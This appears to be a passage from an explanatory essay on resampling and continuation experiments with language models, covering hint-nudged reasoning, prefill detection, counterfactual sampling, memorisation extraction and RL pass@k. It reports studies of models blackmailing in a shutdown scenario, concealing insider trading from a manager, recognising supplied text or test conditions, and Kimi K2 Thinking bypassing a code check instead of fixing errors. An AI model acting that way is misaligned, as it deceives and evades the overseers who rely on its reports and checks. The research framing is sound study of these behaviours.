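In another experiment, Macar and colleagues moved a model's reasoning from a prompt containing a hint to the same prompt without the hint. They first had DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answer multiple-choice exam questions, 100 times each with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and 100 times each without one. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they chose one response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

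Macar and colleagues cut each response after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on to the end. Each time, they placed the partial reasoning after the question without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The hinted answer became more common as they included more of the reasoning, usually gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. So reasoning written under the influence of a hint can influence a model's answer even when the model never sees the hint. They call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly changes many small choices, such as which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders. Across all their responses, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

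Some of the rise comes from the selection effect described earlier, because all 40 responses end in the hinted answer. To estimate how much of the hint's effect passes through the text, an evaluator could use hinted responses regardless of which answer they end in. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer at a rate of 0.50 with the hint and 0.20 without it. If the rate is 0.35 when the model continues from the first half of these responses with the hint removed, half of the effect passes through that half of the text.

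The study of job candidates looks at a hidden influence in a similar way. Qwen3-8B assessed the same CV under names typical of white men or black women, and almost never mentioned race or gender. For each version, Macar and colleagues generated 500 responses and resampled once from every sentence, then averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Sentences that favoured one answer tended to appear more often under one kind of name, with a correlation of 0.25. A separate regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to which groups of sentences appeared. That figure doesn't come from resampling, so it has the earlier problem that a sentence can predict the answer without causing it.

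### Text the model would not have written

Most of the replacement sentences so far came from the model itself. Text is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if it came from elsewhere and the model would not plausibly have written it there. Macar and colleagues compared the two by inserting sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as ones that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested a pause. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled from the model at the chosen position and kept sentences with the intended meaning.

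Off-policy insertions barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing (reporting Kyle's conduct to someone else). On-policy insertions had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The table gives the share of insertions that had no visible effect on the text immediately afterwards, including in a separate test on maths problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
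|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Sampled at that position | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, the model ignored inserted sentences least often when they were on-policy, meaning sampled from the model itself. In maths, it ignored on-policy sentences most often, and handwritten ones changed its line of reasoning more frequently. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. On-policy insertions are therefore not always more effective.

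The sentences also differed in content. A typical handwritten one was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a sampled one was "However, that's speculative", which came directly after a speculative idea. Sampled sentences may have had more effect partly because they fit the preceding text more closely. An AI agent that could see the model's token probabilities also wrote sentences to insert, but these had less effect than sampled ones, so making the words likely isn't enough to match the effect of sampled sentences.

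Both kinds of edit measure real causal effects. On-policy edits estimate what happens when the model itself reasons differently, while off-policy edits estimate what happens when someone else adds a sentence, as an attacker or a safety system might. Off-policy effects can also be large. In the grid-world study, the added sentence usually switched the forced action.

### When models recognise supplied text

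Evaluators often use prefilling, which means they write the start of a model's answer, its reasoning or an earlier turn of the conversation, and then sample continuations. If the supplied text matches the model's own output token for token, the network can't distinguish the two, since its state would be the same. But supplied text usually differs in style or content, and the network could use those differences to detect it.

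In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when someone else wrote part of their earlier text. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions with two options, such as indie games or blockbusters, and for each model kept those on which it gave the same preference across seven wordings. They then inserted text as the model's own that argued for one option, usually the one it did not prefer. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else, and separately checked whether its final answer had moved away from the inserted position.

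Claude Opus 4.5 identified supplied text that opposed its preference as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared. It never identified unaltered responses as foreign. The most effective way of asking raised detection of altered reasoning to 95%. When its reasoning was altered, the model returned to its own preference in 48.6% of cases, often without identifying the text as foreign. Across all models, this resistance was almost uncorrelated with detection (correlation 0.08). Detection depended mainly on differences in style, and resistance mainly on whether the text conflicted with the model's preference.

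The results were less clear in more realistic settings. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of supplied transcripts in which an AI had begun to misbehave, but the test included no comparable transcripts that it had written, so we can't tell how often it would wrongly disown its own. In coding tasks, some models were more likely to claim authorship of successful work than of failed work, and Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successes. Hidden formatting tags that a software tool had accidentally added to some messages also influenced the answers. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret these abilities as sensitivity to a range of cues rather than a general sense of authorship.

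A model that answers "not me" when asked whether it wrote a text may not have noticed this while continuing the text. The question is new text, as in the secret-number game, and may itself prompt the comparison. When Wang and colleagues had models continue altered conversations without asking who wrote them, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the change, and they rarely did. However, resistance shows that models can behave differently on supplied text without remarking on it.

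This affects what an evaluator can conclude from a rate measured after supplied text. Suppose a model continues misconduct in 20% of the transcripts it treats as its own and in none of those it treats as someone else's. If it treats 35% of the evaluator's transcripts as someone else's, the measured rate is 0.65 × 0.20 = 13%. That rate is correct for those transcripts, but it understates how often the model would continue misconduct it had begun itself.

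Wang and colleagues cite the 2026 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as examples of safety evaluations that rely on prefilling. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports improvements over Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but slightly greater susceptibility to prefills and harmful system prompts. It also reports that statements that the model is being tested are significantly more common in Sonnet 5's output than in that of earlier models. A change in a prefill score can come from a change in the model's tendency to go along with misconduct or in its ability to recognise supplied text. Reporting detection and resistance separately, as Wang and colleagues recommend, would help to distinguish these causes.

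A model can also behave differently when it takes over a task partway through than when it starts the task from scratch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview did not go rogue on research tasks it started itself, but the results differed significantly when it had to continue from an existing trajectory. The two rates are measured from different prefixes, so neither is a correction of the other. If a model would begin sabotage by itself once in 10,000 tasks and then carry on half the time, its overall rate of sustained sabotage would be one in 20,000. The continuation test can estimate only how often the model carries on.

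### New random draws or the same ones

Resampling can show that a sentence raises the blackmail rate from 0.3 to 0.6, but not whether a particular run that ended in blackmail would have ended differently without that sentence, because the new continuations use new random numbers.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make this distinction using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation. In an intervention, one changes something and observes new outcomes. A counterfactual is what would have happened in a given case if one thing had been different and all the chance events had stayed the same. Generating a counterfactual from a language model means changing the text and reusing the random numbers from the original run. In these terms, Bogdan and colleagues' "counterfactual importance" is an interventional measure,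 since it compares outcomes across new draws.

The answer to a counterfactual question depends on how the sampling rule uses its random numbers. Suppose a model could comply with a request, refuse it or ask a question, and editing the prefix changes the probabilities as follows.

| | Comply | Refuse | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| After the edit | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

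The sampling rule described earlier lays the options along a line, here in the order of the table. Before the edit, the model refuses when the random number is between 0.4 and 0.6. After the edit, it refuses when the number is between 0.1 and 0.5 and asks a question when it is between 0.5 and 1. So with the same random numbers, half of the runs that refused would have asked a question instead, even though the edit made refusal more likely.

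The Gumbel-max method takes the logarithm of each option's probability, adds a separate random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and picks the option with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as the line. But if a run refused before the edit, reusing its random numbers always produces a refusal afterwards. The edit doubled the probability of refusing, raised that of asking by only a quarter, and lowered that of complying, so "refuse" keeps the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) relies on this property, called counterfactual stability, to keep the new text consistent with the original.

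Counting continuations before and after the edit gives the same rates under both sampling rules, so the counts can't show whether half of the refusals would have changed or none. More generally, Ravfogel and colleagues point out that even complete knowledge of the effects of interventions doesn't settle counterfactuals. They choose the Gumbel method partly because it has a long history in research on how people make choices, and they accept that other methods are possible.

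An evaluator who controls the sampling program can record its random numbers and replay them. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this to generate versions of student essays that would earn a different mark. It changes the target score in the prompt and reuses the random numbers, so the new essay stays similar to the original. When nobody recorded the random numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues draw values that could have produced the observed tokens. Many sets of values fit, so this gives a range of possible counterfactual texts.

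Researchers can also edit the model instead of the text. In one experiment, they edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then reused the same random numbers to regenerate 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Of the new versions, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed, and in one sentence the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became Pope Hadrian. Reusing the random numbers doesn't keep the rest of the text fixed, because once one token differs, the network computes new probabilities for every token after it. If an edit changes the length of the text, a random number that selected one word may also end up selecting a word in a different part of the sentence.

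### The network between the texts

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effects through later sentences that it makes more or less likely. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises it for this reason as computationally demanding and not very local. The paper proposes keeping the existing response and measuring how removing earlier parts affects a given later sentence. In a related test inside the network, Bogdan and colleagues prevented later tokens from drawing on one sentence and measured how those tokens' probabilities changed. Across their 20 responses, the results had an average correlation of 0.20 with the influence that resampling found between pairs of sentences, and 0.34 for sentences close together. The agreement is limited partly because both estimates are noisy and partly because resampling includes indirect effects.

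An edit to the prefix changes the activations at every later position. Suppose adding "But is that ethical?" lowers the blackmail rate from 0.6 to 0.3. The network may have represented the harm to Kyle, and that representation may have made blackmail less likely. Or the network may have learned from its training text that people who ask this question usually choose a milder course. Either would produce the same drop. The experiment shows how the added sentence affects the text that follows, under a given prompt and sampling rule, but not what computation produces the effect.

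## What success and failure to reach the target show about stored knowledge

An evaluator can sometimes tell from continuations what information a network holds without knowing how the network computes them. If a model reproduces a long passage from a novel word for word, its weights almost certainly contain information about that passage. If it fails to, the weights may still contain that information, because another prefix or sampling rule might have produced the passage.

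Suppose a model receives 50 tokens from a novel and reproduces the next 50 verbatim in 1% of samples. That rate is the product of 50 token probabilities, so their geometric mean is 0.01^(1/50), or about 0.91. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 0.5 would write the passage about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

When the target is a single known sequence, the evaluator can compute this rate, q(x), exactly without sampling. The network processes the whole passage in one forward pass, and the evaluator multiplies the probabilities, after any cut-offs are applied, that the network gives to the actual next tokens.

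An older test for memorised text lets the model continue greedily and checks for an exact match. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test misses much of the text that repeated sampling can extract. In one example, Pythia 12B reproduced 36 tokens of a passage under greedy decoding but got the 37th wrong, because the correct token ranked second. When sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the same model produces all 50 tokens correctly 16.2% of the time, so 14 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one exact copy. The paper also tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pythia models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from the 2.8-billion-parameter version, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%.

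### What a hit has to rule out

To conclude that the weights hold a passage, an evaluator has to show that the prefix doesn't make the text predictable. Continuing "1, 2, 3" correctly for 50 tokens only shows that a model can count, and a model that repeats a chorus may be copying it from earlier in the prefix. The evaluator also has to show that the model scores far lower on comparable text it wasn't trained on. Otherwise, the model might be producing the passage from a general command of the language.

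Hayes and colleagues used spam emails from outside the training data for this comparison. With 500,000 attempts per passage, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had at least a 90% chance of reproducing 4.4% of the Enron passages, but only 0.3% of the spam passages. To reach that 90% chance, a passage needs a probability of at least about five in a million per attempt, or a geometric mean of 0.78 per token. Spam and office emails may differ in how formulaic they are, so the 0.3% is only a rough guide to how many Enron passages would reach this threshold by chance.

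Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied a stricter test to 200 books and 14 models. Starting every ten characters in each book, they used 50 tokens as the prefix and the next 50 as the target. They counted a passage as extracted if the target's probability was at least 0.1%, a geometric mean of 0.87 per token. For comparison, they ran Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. In one of these novels, they tested about 62,000 passages. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and the highest averaged just under 0.5 per token. The extraction threshold is a trillion times higher than 10⁻¹⁵, so chance is not a plausible explanation for passages that pass it.

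We can also measure in bits how much the weights contribute. Singling out a continuation of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 6.6 bits for a probability of 0.01 and 50 bits for 10⁻¹⁵. If a model writes a passage 1% of the time, but would write it at most once in 10¹⁵ attempts if it had never seen the passage, its weights supply at least 43 bits about that passage.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few popular ones almost completely. Cooper and colleagues gave it the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a deterministic method that keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. The model produced a near-exact copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Their program supplied the next chapter heading whenever generation would have stopped at the end of a chapter. The opening and the chapter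 headings make up very little of the 304-page book, so nearly all of the text must have come from the weights.

A hit doesn't show where the model learned the text. Another model, Phi 4, was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it could reproduce a few passages from one. These included verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, both of which appear in many other places.

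A hit also doesn't show where in the network the information is stored or what form it takes. The network might store a passage in a small group of weights or spread it across most of them. It might link each phrase to the next, or combine general knowledge of the author's style with a few specific details. A hit is therefore evidence that the network uses stored information, but not that it uses any particular algorithm.

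### Misses caused by the target or the prefix

A model that changes one comma in a passage has still memorised it, but an exact-match test counts this as a miss. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts continuations that differ from the original by a few tokens. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B writes the exact text 14.3% of the time. Two close variants add 14.8% and 6.7%, so the model produces an exact or near-exact copy at least 35.8% of the time.

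For OLMo 2 32B and text from Wikipedia, allowing small differences from the target raised the share of passages above the 0.1% threshold from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages, the rate rose from 0 to more than 0.85. It can rise this much because a single target token outside the top-k cut-off makes an exact match impossible, even if the model gives all the other tokens a high probability.

Measuring the near-exact rate is harder because the evaluator can't check every variant. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² texts differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places. Plain sampling would take about 100,000 continuations to measure a rate of 0.1% reliably. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search to find highly probable continuations, then add up the exact probabilities of the ones close enough to the passage. The total is a lower bound, because the search may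 miss some variants that qualify but the sum includes none that don't. This method takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. A looser target also makes accidental matches more likely, so the evaluator has to repeat the comparison with unseen text.

A longer prefix can also extract stored text that a shorter one misses. In the study of books, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The weights were the same in both tests, so the shorter prefixes had missed most of what the model had stored. Longer prefixes still extracted only the copyright notice from a novel the model had not seen, so the added context does not make just any novel predictable.

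### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model knows but doesn't produce even in 1,000 attempts. They define knowledge by how well a score ranks possible answers. For each question, they form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

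A score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use the activations. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score.

The study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and added the true answer if the model had not produced it. Another language model judged which answers were correct. The external scores were the probability of the model writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the model writing "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's activations after it had processed the question and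 a candidate answer.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma usually answered "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of writing the answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

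The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average gap was 40% of the best external score, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required that the model had never produced a correct answer in any wording.

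Zero hits in 1,000 attempts does limit how often the answer appears in the model's continuations, and these results don't contradict that. They suggest that a model can have information that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones even if it rarely produces the right one. It is less clear how far this amounts to knowing the answer.

Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. Most people would struggle to find two factors of 9,991 but can easily check that 97 × 103 is correct. The probe reads the activations only after the candidate answer is in the text, so its success doesn't show that the model represented "Volvo Buses" when it had processed only the question. Gekhman and colleagues compare the gap to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. But a person in that state is already looking for the word, while the probe shows only how the network responds once the answer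 is supplied.

The probe also learned from labelled answers to 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds. It might have picked up general signs of a plausible answer, such as a match between a singer's country and a record label's. A text-only classifier trained on the same answers would show how much such signs contribute. One possible bias would have lowered the 9% figure. The model had written all the correct answers in the training set under greedy decoding, so if the probe had merely learned to recognise answers the model tends to write, it would have given low scores to answers the model never wrote.

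A random score would put the true answer first one time in five when there are four incorrect candidates, as in the Volvo example. The 9% is therefore more impressive if the samples usually contained many different wrong answers. The probe can also rank every pair correctly without rating the right answer as more likely correct than not. In the Volvo example, it gave the right answer, "Volvo Buses", a 0.465 chance of being correct. It gave "Volvo" 0.080, barely above the 0.065 it gave "BMW Group".

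Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge by comparison with every possible external score, but could test only three. The probability of "True" was always the best, and it largely explains why Llama's gap was small. Some knowledge therefore shows up when a model judges an answer but not when it writes one. A better prompt might reveal more, so the measured gap depends partly on which prompts the researchers tried.

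The same experiment shows that a correct short answer among many samples can be weak evidence of stored knowledge. At least one of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct for 44.3% of questions, but the sampled answer with the highest probe score was correct for only 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from guessing. A model that tries hundreds of record labels may eventually name the right one without having stored anything about the musician, but it can't reproduce 50 tokens of a novel this way.

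### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The difference between hits and misses is also central to a dispute about how models learn to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Some researchers think this teaches the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, while others think it mainly raises its success rate on problems it could already solve.

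Both sides use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with continuation rate q, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. With one attempt it is the ordinary success rate, and as k grows it approaches the share of problems that the model solves at least occasionally. The single-attempt rate can fall while the many-attempt rate rises, or the reverse.

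| | Rate on problem A | Rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.997 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that, in several families of models, those trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the base models (the versions before this training) overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts on the Minerva maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. To check whether the base models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning.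 They concluded that reinforcement learning had not given the models new ways of reasoning.

Later work on maths and physics mostly agrees. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong under greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 samples, so its greedy failures did not show that it was unable to solve them. The paper also reports that longer training can modestly improve reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model again overtook the trained one by 64 attempts, but the test had only 30 problems, so a difference of a few percentage points amounts to one or two problems.

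Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with the versions they started from, all of which already produced long written reasoning. He divided each gain in the one-attempt success rate into three parts:

gain = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the part of the gain that comes from answering before the length limit, and reliability is the part that comes from being right more often after finishing. Reach comes from problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts. Because a model can miss a problem eight times by chance, Yang subtracts the base model's success on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight attempts.

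When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the base model's success rate rose from 0.44 to 0.80 when the limit was raised to 64,000, compared with the trained model's 0.68 at 4,000. Much of the apparent gain in ability therefore came from the length limit. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang resampled them or read the solutions. The main physics set left out problems that one base model never solved, which limits how much reach could appear there, but Yang also checked a set without this filter.

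### Evidence for new abilities

Some results suggest the opposite, especially for agents that use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as one for a film's director and another for the director's nationality. An agent that can search only once can't answer these from search results, however many attempts it gets, so the researchers varied both the number of steps allowed and the number of attempts.

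With 64 attempts of up to five steps each, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On maths problems, which were not part of the training, each model solved three that the other missed. The results for searches in sequence are consistent with an increase in ability, but there are too few of them to establish one.

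*KARL* (2026) reports a larger difference. After training, an agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in 16, which the paper interprets as learning beyond what the base model knew. But a higher success rate on problems the base model already solved occasionally can produce the same result. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 20%, two attempts succeed 36% of the time, compared with 28% for 16 attempts before training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports improvements at one and 32 attempts, which could also come from higher success rates on problems the model rarely solved before.

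A controlled experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) provides better evidence. Its hardest problems required shortcuts, and the base model could not practically solve them even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved them reliably within 16 attempts. The result shows that such an increase can happen, but because the setting was artificial, it does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

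The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Zhai and colleagues define the limit of a model's ability as the set of problems it could solve with unlimited attempts. But without sampling cut-offs, a language model gives every token some probability, so it would eventually write every solution that fits within the length limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would succeed given astronomically many attempts, but argue that success within 128 or 1,024 attempts is still informative because that many attempts is practical. On this view, the boundary between a new ability and a higher success rate depends on how many attempts one is willing to make.

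Training can also make a practically unsolvable problem easy without teaching any new step. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model chooses each one correctly with probability 0.3. It solves the problem about six times in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the model succeeds 35% of the time and will almost always solve the problem within 16 attempts.

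Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning works this way. Yang found that nine of ten randomly sampled new steps from trained models also appeared in the base models' samples. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which training mainly affected a few tokens where the reasoning could go in different directions. Inserting the trained model's choices at those points recovered most of its accuracy. A base model that fails 1,024 times may therefore be able to take every step of the solution but hardly ever take them all in the same attempt.

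## What continuation rates show about beliefs, preferences and motives

A program can often write text that looks deceptive without having any deceptive mechanism. Shkolnikov gives the example of a program that only flips coins. One fair coin decides whether it writes that it will trade on inside information, and another decides whether it writes that it will admit this or hide it. In a quarter of runs, the program writes that it will trade and hide the trade. If the first coin came up "trade" 90% of the time and the second came up "hide" 90% of the time, the share would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

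An evaluator could detect the coins by comparing runs with and without a trade, because the program outputs promises to hide the truth at the same rate in both. Shkolnikov uses "deceit" only for cases where a system misrepresents what it knows in order to mislead someone and achieve an objective. To establish that a misleading output is deceit in this sense, an evaluator has to show that the model preferred the output, and that it did so because misleading someone had an advantage. The strongest claim also requires showing that the objective came from the model itself.

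### From a misleading output to a preference

Shkolnikov counts a model as preferring an answer if it gives that answer a higher probability than the alternative before the sampling rule picks one. If the truthful answer has a probability of 0.8 and the false one 0.2, about one run in five will contain a falsehood that the model did not prefer. He uses the term "selection misattribution" for the mistake of treating such a falsehood as the model's preference.

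He tested this with the two models from his secret-number experiment, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each read a 20-line equipment log and answered questions such as whether more than four entries recorded something going offline. The sampling cut-offs excluded the false answer in all but 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those remaining cases, about one sampled answer in five was false.

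This mistake arises mainly with single outputs. An evaluator who samples a yes-or-no answer many times from one prefix will recover the two probabilities, apart from the effect of cut-offs. A preference is harder to infer from the rate for a long transcript, because that rate also averages over random choices made earlier in the text.

Checking only which answer ranks first can also miss a change in the answers' probabilities. Suppose the probability of a false denial rises from 0.05 to 0.40 when the denial becomes profitable. The truthful answer still ranks first, but the profit affects how the model answers.

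### Whether the advantage of misleading matters

A model may prefer a false answer because it has miscounted or because it tends to say "no". Shkolnikov calls treating such a preference as deceit "utility misattribution". The evaluator needs to compare falsehoods that bring an advantage with falsehoods that don't. For example, a trader who denies an illegal trade keeps the profit, while one who falsely confesses to a trade gains nothing. The evaluator also needs to ask each question in two forms, one in which "yes" admits the trade and one in which "no" does, so that a habit of saying "no" isn't mistaken for concealment.

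Shkolnikov's main experiment adapts a 2023 study of GPT-4 by Scheurer and colleagues. The model plays Alpha, an automated trading system that receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asks whether it had inside information. Shkolnikov's program generated all the text before the answer, and he measured how the model divided its probability between the truthful answer and the one that concealed the tip.

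In one version of the prompt, Amy knows only what Alpha's report tells her. In another, she already knows about the tip. Even when the answer had no effect on the profits, the models favoured concealment more if Amy didn't know, on average by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The difference depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "yes" was the truthful answer, but only 8 points and 1 point when "no" was.

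The result suggests that the models take account of whether Amy can be misled, but repetition in the prompt is a simpler explanation. The truthful answer, that someone told Alpha about the merger before it was public, appears twice in the version where Amy knows about the tip. This repetition may make the answer more likely regardless of what Amy believes. A follow-up experiment varied Amy's records of the trade but did not establish that her beliefs explain the effect.

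Shkolnikov also told Alpha to maximise quarterly returns. A model pursuing this goal should conceal more when concealment protects the profits and less when it forfeits them. On questions where "yes" was truthful, the instruction increased concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment protected the profits, and by 3 and 4 points when it forfeited them. However, the models did poorly on questions that checked whether they understood which answer would cost Alpha its profits, so they may have misunderstood the payoff rather than ignored it.

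### Where an objective comes from

A deceptive strategy can come from the prompt or from the training text. Shkolnikov uses the term "emergence misattribution" for concluding too quickly that a model developed the strategy independently. To test for this, he compared three prompts. The first gave the model only its role as Alpha. In the second, he added the goal of keeping the profits and told the model that admitting the tip would forfeit them. In the third, he also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis.

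Spelling out the strategy increased concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving only the objective and circumstances. When the models reasoned first, their reasoning often stated the answer before it was measured. With the reasoning cut off before that point, the differences were 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. So giving the models a motive to conceal did not have the same effect as telling them to conceal. This doesn't show that the models can't devise such a strategy, and any concealment under the prompt without the strategy could still come from stories about fraud in their training text.

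If everything learned in training counts as coming from outside the model, no experiment could show that an objective originated in the model, because training set all its weights. A more useful question is whether the same objective guides the model across many prompts that don't supply it. These experiments can't show this, since they used one fictional scenario with varied names and details. They also come from a single-author preprint, cover two models, and mostly measure forced yes-or-no answers. The comparison of the three prompts was not preregistered.

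The blackmail scenario raises the same problem. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect there, but even if removing the threat of shutdown had lowered the blackmail rate, the model might have been protecting itself, protecting the goals the prompt gave its character, or continuing the story the way such stories usually go. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an experiment in which deleting the prompt's instruction about the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals reduced blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%. This shows that the instruction affected the blackmail rate, but not whether it gave the model a motive or brought out one the model already had.

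Further comparisons can rule out some motives. The same post describes a coding task in which a check stopped Kimi K2 Thinking from submitting its work because of existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. If it thought that it wasn't supposed to fix them, it should sometimes have said so when asked what someone else should do in that situation, but it never did. The post concludes that the model was being lazy. It defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many contexts, so the claim doesn't require a particular state inside the network.

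### Inferring a belief from many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to beliefs. They ask whether one number can predict how a model answers many different questions about the same case. They interpret this number as the model's degree of belief and call it a latent variable because they infer it from the answers.

The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with unknown results. Nine models answered 16 prompts about each of 500 cases of each kind. They judged how likely something was in three prompts and made a decision in the other 13, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet on the diagnosis. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the probability of winning is above one third. Other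 prompts gave that threshold directly or expressed it through the penalties for different errors.

If z is the degree of belief and a is a yes-or-no decision, their model of the answers is

log(P(a = yes) / P(a = no)) = α + β · log(z / (1 − z))

The method fits α and β separately for each prompt and requires β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If β is 3 and the model is equally likely to accept or decline a bet when z is one third, it will accept 89% of the time when z is 0.5 and 11% when z is 0.2. The method also assumes that, once z is known, one answer gives no further information about another.

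To test the method, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the method to two subjects and tested it on the third. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

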